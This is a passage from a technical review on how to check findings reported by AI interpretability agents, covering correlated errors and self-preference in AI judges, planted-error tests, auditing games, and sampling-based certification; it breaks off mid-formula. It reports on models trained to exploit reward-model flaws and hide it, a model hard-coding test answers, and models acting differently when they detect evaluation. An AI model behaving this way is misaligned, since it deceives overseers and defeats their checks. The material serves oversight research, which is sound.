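The argument for using several AI reviewers has three premises: reviewers find errors, more reviewers find more errors, and their misses are independent.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers can catch errors in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best of 11 AI systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best reviewer caught 71.6%. Newer models may do better. But the catch rate depends heavily on the errors and the reviewer. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewers on 115 papers, each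 with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best caught only 27% of the alterations. That reviewer ran on a small model and sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review.

The second premise holds if the reviewers differ enough. Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, and six models together caught 83.3% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' study. But when Litvak ran the same models three times, the extra runs found no new errors. Qiu and Gill found that a second copy of the same reviewer didn't help a coding agent, which solved 77% of 105 problems with one reviewer and 75% with two.

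Pooling reviews also combines their false alarms. Litvak's systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct. When Nguyen and colleagues offered their reviewer to the public, users complained most often about false alarms and nitpicks.

The third premise determines how much protection the extra reviewers give. If two reviewers each miss a share m of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

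probability that both miss an error = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. For an agent that reports 300 false findings, the correlation means the pair will accept 36 of them instead of 12.

Adding reviewers may not solve this, for the same reason that rerunning an agent can't remove a flaw shared by every run. If half of all errors are ones that either every reviewer notices or none does, even a hundred such reviewers will all miss 10% of errors.

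Litvak's results suggest that models from different companies miss some of the same errors. The best system from each of the five companies tested missed between 29 and 70 errors. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about two of the same errors, but they missed at least seven. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, he deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the omission. In an interpretability report, the missing information might be the number of hypotheses the agent tried and abandoned.

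### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

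Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers measured

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable ones were more similar to each other. The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama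 did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of judges choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. They estimated how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct |
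|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Both groups of leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Leading and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Case difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since adjusting for how hard the small models found each case barely changed the correlation among leading models.

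Unanimous agreement can therefore be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, judged against the majority answer of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

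### Judges that favor their own work

An AI reviewer may also be too generous to work produced by the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those by people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew.

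Favoritism is hard to separate from quality, since a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, addressed this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 medical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each one. Every model favored its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. This happened even though the judges weren't told who had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias, so hiding authorship doesn't eliminate it.

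The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older model families and found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer's wording reduced the effect by 61%. This suggests that judges favor familiar text, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

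*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, reports no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for the quality of the work, though the judges varied widely. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The paper recommends comparing this with how often the judge chooses a wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

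Whether this counts as favoritism matters less for an acceptance test, because a reviewer that shares the misconception behind a false finding may accept the finding without favoring the author.

### Blind spots in interpretability

These studies didn't test reviewers of interpretability findings, so nobody knows how strongly such reviewers' errors are correlated. But the reviewers could easily share at least three mistakes.

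One error AI models share is relying on their memory of the same papers. GPT-5 recalled much of the indirect-object circuit while judging Claude's explanations of it, so the two may agree because of their training data rather than the experiment.

Another shared error is mistaking correlation for cause, as the Gemini agent did in the Llama-3-8B circuit. A reviewer that makes this error would accept a correlational finding without asking for an ablation.

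Reviewers may also prefer tidy explanations. A report that head 9.9 finds the name and copies it is easier to follow than one that also covers backup heads and failed patches. Bai and colleagues warn that reviewers who read only the paper judge the story's appeal rather than its truth. If judges do favor familiar text, a standard account of a circuit may get more credit than an unusual but accurate one.

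### What the remedies can do

Choosing a reviewer from a different company is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it does less to prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel.

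Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. Leading and small open models had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding the small models raised the six leading models' majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the best three leading models did better on their own. Adversarial review doesn't require a vote, though, because one valid counterexample refutes a general claim, and the stronger reviewers can rerun it. A weak reviewer can therefore be useful if it finds errors that the others miss and its false alarms don't take too long to check.

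Taking the lowest score has a similar effect to requiring every reviewer to accept. Khan and colleagues used the lower of two judges' grades for HyVE partly because this stops a judge from raising its own model's grade unless the other judge agrees. A false finding then passes only if both judges miss the problem, so the earlier formula applies. This rule also increases false rejections. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct findings, together they reject 19% if their errors are independent, or 14.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

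Hiding the author's reasoning prevents it from swaying the reviewer. The reviewer still needs the exact claim, the code and the data, and it should form its own view before seeing the author's defense. But the author's reasoning may contain signs of cheating, such as a plan to disguise a forbidden method, so a separate monitor should read the full transcript and pass on any suspected problem without the author's arguments.

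### Planting false findings

None of these remedies measures how many errors a particular group of reviewers will miss. An evaluator can estimate that by mixing findings known to be false into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they accept.

Test models with known mechanisms are a good source of findings in which to plant errors. The evaluator could take a correct explanation and swap the roles of two components, or report an ablation that would give the same result under a rival explanation. Other planted findings should omit something, such as the control heads, the abandoned hypotheses or the type of replacement used in an ablation. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, and Litvak had to delete text to make the test hard enough.

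The set should also include correct findings, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted error. The evaluator can then calculate each reviewer's miss rate and false-rejection rate, and how often two reviewers miss the same error. Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent would underestimate this last figure.

A small set of planted errors can't establish a very low miss rate. If a reviewer catches all of 50 planted errors, its true miss rate on similar errors could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

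The larger problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a reviewer could do well on the test but miss the errors that matter most. If the evaluator uses a language model to write the false findings, that model may leave out the same errors that the reviewers miss. The evaluator should therefore add real errors discovered later to the next version of the test. The evaluator should also keep the planted findings secret and make them look like ordinary reports, or the reviewers may learn to recognize them.

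### Questions to leave to a person

Human reviewers also miss errors, as the experts who tested MechEvalAgent did, so repeating the whole review would be a poor use of their time. They would do better to focus on what the finding covers and what the report leaves out.

AI reviewers could confirm the effect of zeroing a "belief head" in Pythia-1B, but a person should decide whether that effect supports a general theory of how language models form beliefs. An AI reviewer may raise this question too, but if all the AI reviewers accept the same overly broad claim, their reviews won't reveal the error.

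## Usefulness for a practical task as a test of a finding

Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a finding. Another way to test a finding is to give it to someone and see whether they do better at a practical task. The evaluator chooses the task, the score and the time allowed in advance. One group then does the task with the finding and another does it without. The finding passes if the *uplift* is clearly above zero:

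uplift = success rate with the finding − success rate without it

The group without the finding should have everything else that the group with the finding has, including the model's outputs. Suppose an agent reports that a feature for Spanish is active while a model writes a reply in Spanish. Someone with this finding can predict the language of the next sentence better than someone who knows nothing about the reply, but no better than someone who has read it.

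### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which have checkable answers and stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

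The team mainly argues that researchers easily fool themselves without such tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. These scores didn't show what the autoencoders were good for. The team learned more when it tested a prediction that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, and found that they mostly didn't.

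A finding can also be useful without being a full explanation. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognized when it was being tested. Simple steering dealt with this more effectively than complex methods did, and nobody had to trace the circuit behind the recognition.

### A hidden objective

In an auditing game, auditors look for a problem that researchers have planted in a model. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model was trained on documents about a fictional study of 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. To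 win, auditors had to find the motive behind the odd behavior, and three of four human teams did so.

In July 2025, Anthropic had an agent play the same game using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time on its own and 42% when an outer loop combined the findings of many agents. Anthropic called interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data "key" to winning. It also warned that it had used this game to develop the agent, so the results might not carry over to other models.

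It is less clear what the interpretability tools added to the search. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the 2025 agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the fictional study but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been an elaborate way of searching for incriminating documents, which might not exist for a naturally trained model.

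Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a new tool, the *natural-language autoencoder*, on a version of the game. It is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers trained the pair on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

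This is a real uplift, though the agents still failed more than 85% of the time. The researchers also read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for flaws in reward models, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The same tool didn't reveal the motive at a later layer. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they froze the rules before grading all the runs.

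The uplift also depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search the documents from the first stage of training, the new tool didn't help, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately.

Unlike a human auditor, an agent can play the same game many times without remembering the answer, so evaluators can measure small effects. An evaluator needs about 90 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

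### Many hidden behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and four training methods. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior.

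| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing replies whose first words the helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

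In one case, the choice of baseline determined whether a sparse autoencoder appeared to help. With chat alone, the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but letting the agent choose the first words of the model's replies raised it to 15.

A tool can also fail because the agent uses it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool's output without an agent and found that even when a tool reliably revealed evidence, it often didn't help the agent succeed. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

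The benchmark's pass rule is lenient, since an agent can succeed without knowing which of its ten guesses is right. Every model also has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a normal model. Anthropic tested for such false positives in another blind game, in which a human auditor and an auditing agent had to identify the saboteurs among five models, two of which were benign.

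### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested similar tools on behavior that arose naturally. Its system, CHIVE, looks for surprising replies and edits the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is really 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only one reply contained the error, so the original names had caused it.

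The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A predictor agent read the conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table shows how well the predictors distinguished edits with large effects from those with little or no effect, measured by AUROC on 1,294 edits (0.5 is guessing).

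| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could make more calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

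The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in a different tool. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

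The test excludes some of the best evidence about mechanisms. Predictors weren't allowed to edit the prompt, because that would have been the experiment they were meant to predict, or to change activations, because that would have come close to it. The results therefore don't show that findings from ablation or patching are useless. Nobody knows the highest achievable score either, since some edits may have effects that are impossible to predict without trying them.

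### Why the results differ

A planted motive is usually missing from the conversation, so an auditor has an obvious clue if a model is discussing an omelette and its activations refer to flaws in reward models. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is in the prompt and the behavior is in the reply, so the predictor already has both. The missing information is whether one caused the other, and the tools rarely provided it. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

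The tasks also require different skills, because an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis, while CHIVE supplies one to be judged true or false. Tools might be more useful for thinking of hypotheses, but *Would this change your answer?* gives some reason to doubt that too. The researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior, and described only the behavior to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

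An uplift measured on planted behaviors is therefore weak evidence of an uplift on natural ones. This affects how much weight to give some of Anthropic's published safety assessments, which use these tools to support claims such as that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. *Would this change your answer?* notes that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. It recommends treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

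### Letting experts correct a model

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford, Barez proposes a test involving people who know the subject but not the model. In one example, a medical AI attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency. An agent explains that the model linked the two because the deficiency is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows this assumption doesn't hold for the patient and asks for a correction. The agent then finds the components responsible, compares several ways to edit them and checks for side effects.

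Barez would judge the explanation by whether it helps the doctor notice the error, and would judge the claim about where the error arises by whether the edit fixes it. An explanation that persuades the doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis would fail, even if the doctor liked it. The agenda reports no results yet. A fair trial would include other doctors who get the same notes, diagnosis and time but no explanation. It would also include correct diagnoses, to detect explanations that just make doctors doubt every diagnosis.

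Another of the agenda's examples shows why someone should also check the corrections. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation is that the model ignored the flight, and the agenda suggests jet lag as a more likely diagnosis. But these symptoms after a long flight can indicate a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. The explanation could save the patient's life by drawing the doctor's attention to the flight, but editing the model to favor jet lag could be dangerous.

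### False findings that help

A false finding can be useful if it identifies the right component. Suppose an agent claims that head 9.9 copies whichever name comes first in the sentence, and the task is to find a head that influences which name GPT-2 predicts. Someone with this claim will go straight to head 9.9 instead of searching all 144 heads. The claim passes the test even though its description of the head is wrong.

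Something similar may have happened with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations, which suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The discovery was valuable, but it doesn't prove that the model had any view about the user, because the model could have learned to switch languages from the faulty data without one.

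Luck is easier to deal with. If an auditor succeeds 35% of the time unaided and tries ten worthless findings once each, about three or four will seem useful. Repeating the task with and without each finding would show that most of them don't help.

The evaluator can find out which part of a finding helps by giving a third group an altered version of it. For head 9.9, this version would name the same head but describe a different role. If the third group does as well as the first, the test supports only the claim about location. The evaluator should then choose a task that depends on the role, such as predicting how the head's output changes when the two names swap places.

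### True findings that don't help

The name-mover finding would fail many practical tests. Few people have any use for GPT-2 small today, and the backup heads make the finding a poor guide to disabling the ability. A finding that fails such a test can still be true, but nobody should rely on it for that task.

A task chosen in advance can also miss uses that appear later. The indirect-object circuit became a standard benchmark, and researchers learned from its backup heads to be careful when interpreting ablations. A practical task set in 2022 would probably have measured neither benefit. For the same reason, a rule that rejected every finding without an immediate use would discourage basic research.

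### Which findings to test this way

The test best suits claims about a model's dispositions, since people usually want these claims to predict what the model will do. If an agent reports that a translation model is biased about doctors, someone who has the report should predict the model's errors on new sentences better than someone who has only read its past translations. For some dispositions, such as a model's private suspicion that it is being tested, nobody can observe the right answer, so success on similar tasks with known answers is only indirect evidence.

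Testing for usefulness also works for feature labels that serve as leads. An evaluator can measure whether researchers find relevant features sooner with the labels than with a keyword search of the passages that activate each feature. A rough label may be good enough for this, so passing the test doesn't show that the label is accurate.

A practical task can test a claim about a component's role only if success depends on that role as well as on the component's location. Whole-circuit findings are the least suited to this test, because a practical task seldom depends on every part of a circuit. Someone trying to change one behavior may do just as well with half the circuit as with all of it, so the test can't show what the explanation leaves out.

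## Certifying the agent or verifying each finding

The tests so far judge one finding at a time, which is hard to keep up when an agent reports thousands. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let agents work on optimization theory and physical science for a few weeks. They estimate that they would need months to review everything the agents produced.

There are two broad policies for deciding which of an agent's findings to rely on. Under *certification*, an evaluator measures how often the agent's findings are wrong. If the rate is low enough, people rely on its later findings without checking each one. Under *verification*, every finding has to pass tests on its own evidence, however good the agent's record is.

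### Judging a batch from a sample

Factories often can't inspect every item they make, so they use *acceptance sampling*. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defective items in the sample. For an interpretability agent, the lot might be 10,000 feature labels for one model, and the *sample size* n is the number of labels an auditor checks thoroughly. *Consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a bad lot, and *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting a good one. These correspond to false acceptance and false rejection, but for a whole lot.

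Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. The probability that a random sample contains no wrong labels is (1 − e)ⁿ. If the auditor finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

About 60 checks with no errors put an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, and 300 lower that bound to about 1%. The size of the lot hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But a 5% error rate in a lot of 10,000 labels still means 500 are wrong.

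Requiring a perfect sample also fails many good agents. The table compares three rules.

| Labels checked | Errors allowed | Chance of accepting a lot with 5% wrong | Chance of rejecting a lot with 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 4% |
| 300 | 0 | Almost 0% | 95% |

The first two rules protect the user equally well, but an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time fails the first rule almost half the time. Tripling the sample largely solves this problem.

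An auditor can check an interpretability finding only by running further tests, which can also miss errors, whereas a factory inspector can measure a bolt directly. If the auditor overlooks a fifth of the wrong labels, 60 checks that find no errors put the upper bound on the error rate near 6%, instead of the 5% that would hold if the auditor missed nothing. Checking a larger sample won't reveal a kind of error that no auditor can detect.

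*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both policies. Its system turns a mathematics problem into a program that generates new versions with answers. Experts solved 209 versions that kept the original calculation and found no errors, which puts an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. Some versions came from the same original problem and could share a flaw, so the researchers also counted each of the 149 originals once, which raises the bound to 2.0%. They concluded that further versions of this kind can be used without review. When the system made problems harder by changing the calculation, the experts initially accepted only 75.4%, so the researchers still want each of those audited.

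### What one check adds

Verification depends on how well a check separates true findings from false ones. Let p be the share of an agent's findings that are true, a the share of true findings that pass the check, and b the share of false ones that pass. Then

probability that a passed finding is true = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 findings, 60% of them true, and each check passes 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones.

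| | True findings | False findings | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| After passing one check | 540 | 80 | 0.87 |
| After passing two independent checks | 486 | 16 | 0.97 |

The two checks also discard 114 true findings. The second check adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the final probability is about 0.91.

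The agent's record matters here too, because it is used to estimate p, the probability that a finding is true before it is checked. If 90% of an agent's findings are true, passing one check raises a finding's probability of being true to 0.98. If only 20% are true, passing the same check raises it to 0.53. Measuring an agent's error rate is therefore worthwhile even if nobody intends to certify the agent.

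Evaluators can estimate a and b by planting false findings among true ones. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes testing an AI auditor this way, with 50 claims from each of several agent-written reports.

A passed check may also have tested something other than the claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim from the *artefact*, the code or formal statement that the checking tool runs. A proof checker can correctly accept a statement about m + 5 derivatives when the mathematician's claim was about m + 4. The script that counted either name as a success for head 9.9 also tested something different from the claim.

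Eigner and colleagues recommend having an auditor describe exactly what the artefact tests, then compare that description with the claim. The auditor should also change one detail that ought to matter and run the check again. For example, swapping the right and wrong names wouldn't change that script's result, which would expose the flaw.

Checking only part of a report creates another problem. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks b randomly chosen claims out of n, of which f are false. The chance of missing every false claim is

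q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Suppose half of all reports are entirely correct and the rest contain two false claims each. If a report has 10 claims and 5 pass, the probability that the whole report is correct is 82%. If it has 80 claims and 5 pass, the probability is only 53%, hardly better than before the check. To reach 80% for the longer report, the reviewer would have to check 40 claims.

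An agent can therefore make a report more likely to pass, and the pass less informative, by adding easy, true claims. A reviewer can counter this by first checking the claims that the main conclusion depends on, then sampling from the rest.

### The case for certification

The argument for certification is that an agent that makes few errors in a fair sample of its findings will make few errors later, so checking every finding wastes effort. This argument is sound if four premises hold.

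Certifying an agent from a sample of its findings assumes that its later work will resemble the sample. Labeling features, identifying circuits and making claims about dispositions require different skills, so a low error rate on one kind of finding is weak evidence about the others. In Cheng and colleagues' project, the same system had no detected errors on one kind of problem and many on another. Gemini likewise succeeded on artificial circuits but not on a natural one.

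A larger sample won't fix this. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, points out that more test cases only make the estimate more precise for the population they came from. Applying the estimate to other uses requires a separate argument. Test cases built from one template also provide less independent information than their number suggests.

The evaluator should define the lot narrowly, for example as labels for sparse-autoencoder features in one family of models. The sample should come from the agent's actual findings in that lot. If auditors skip findings that take a long time to check, the sample is no longer random.

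Certifying an agent depends on the agent staying the same, but companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

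An agent's settings can matter as much as its version. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. The model behaved normally with reasoning turned on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share increased when reasoning was turned off. Kaplan studied conduct rather than research skill, but an evaluator who tests an interpretability agent in only one configuration could miss a similar change in another.

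To detect such changes, Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. An evaluator could do the same with an interpretability agent by having it explain a fixed, secret set of components twice, and again after every update.

If developers use the errors found in an audit to fix the agent, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version, just as a held-out test needs new inputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets the same condition for its guarantees about systems that search for relevant items.

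Certifying an agent by its overall error rate can mislead people if the errors are concentrated in the important findings. Suppose an agent reports 950 routine findings, of which 3% are wrong, and 50 surprising ones, of which 40% are wrong. Its overall error rate is just under 5%, and a random sample of 60 findings would contain only about three surprising ones. A certificate stating that the error rate is below 5% would be accurate, but anyone who acted on the surprising findings would often be misled.

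In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three reports by the AI agent of the same name, which analyzes scientific data and reads the literature. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, but the rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and only 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted results. That last rate comes from 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Newer agents may do better, but interpretive statements are usually the ones readers want to use.

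The remedy is to treat important findings as a separate lot. If there are only 50, the auditor should check them all, so certifying the agent saves no work on that lot.

**The agent doesn't behave differently when tested.** An agent might work more carefully during an evaluation than afterward. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and ordinary use and asked which was which. The models scored AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

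The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test behave differently because of it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one study found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated changed how often it took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

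These studies didn't measure whether interpretability agents do worse research when nobody is testing them. An evaluator can largely avoid the problem by choosing which findings to audit only after the agent has submitted its ordinary work. Even if the agent can predict that some findings will be audited, it can't predict which ones. This is a good reason to base certification on real findings and use testbeds only as a first screen.

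### Combining the two policies

A sensible mixed policy runs cheap automatic checks on every finding, has people audit a random sample, and withdraws certification when conditions change.

The automatic checks can rerun the code, trace each number to its source and compare the effect with that of control heads. A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the finding is false. The provenance checker in *Beyond fabrication* was usually right when it confirmed that a number came from the stated experiment, but most of the numbers it couldn't confirm were traceable too. Suppose a similar check passes 40% of true findings and 2% of false ones, and 60% of findings are true. A pass then raises the probability that a finding is true from 0.6 to 0.97, while a failure lowers it only to 0.48. Findings that fail such a check should go to another check rather than be rejected.

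Human auditors can then concentrate on doubtful findings without ignoring the rest. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule for this:

1. The agent or a separate model gives each finding a confidence score.
2. An expert checks every finding below a threshold and a random share γ of those above it.
3. If a spot check above the threshold finds an error, the threshold rises sharply. Each error found below it lowers it slightly.

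The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape the expert near a chosen level α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that

|share of errors that escape − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / N

where η sets how fast the threshold moves and N is the expected number of errors the agent makes. The proof doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate or the agent to stay the same, so it avoids two of the main weaknesses of ordinary certification. In tests on screening harmful responses, labeling data and annotating interviews, the share of missed errors was generally close to the target, though it was slightly too high in a few cases.

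The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With γ at 5% and η at 0.01, the bound is 120/N, so the agent must make about 1,200 errors before the bound is within ten percentage points of the target. This could work for millions of feature labels but not for a few dozen circuits. The method also assumes the expert is always right, and it counts a trivial error the same as a serious one.

Replacing the human auditors with a judge model may not save much. If a judge passes a share q of all findings, the share that is true is

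p = (q − b) / (a − b)

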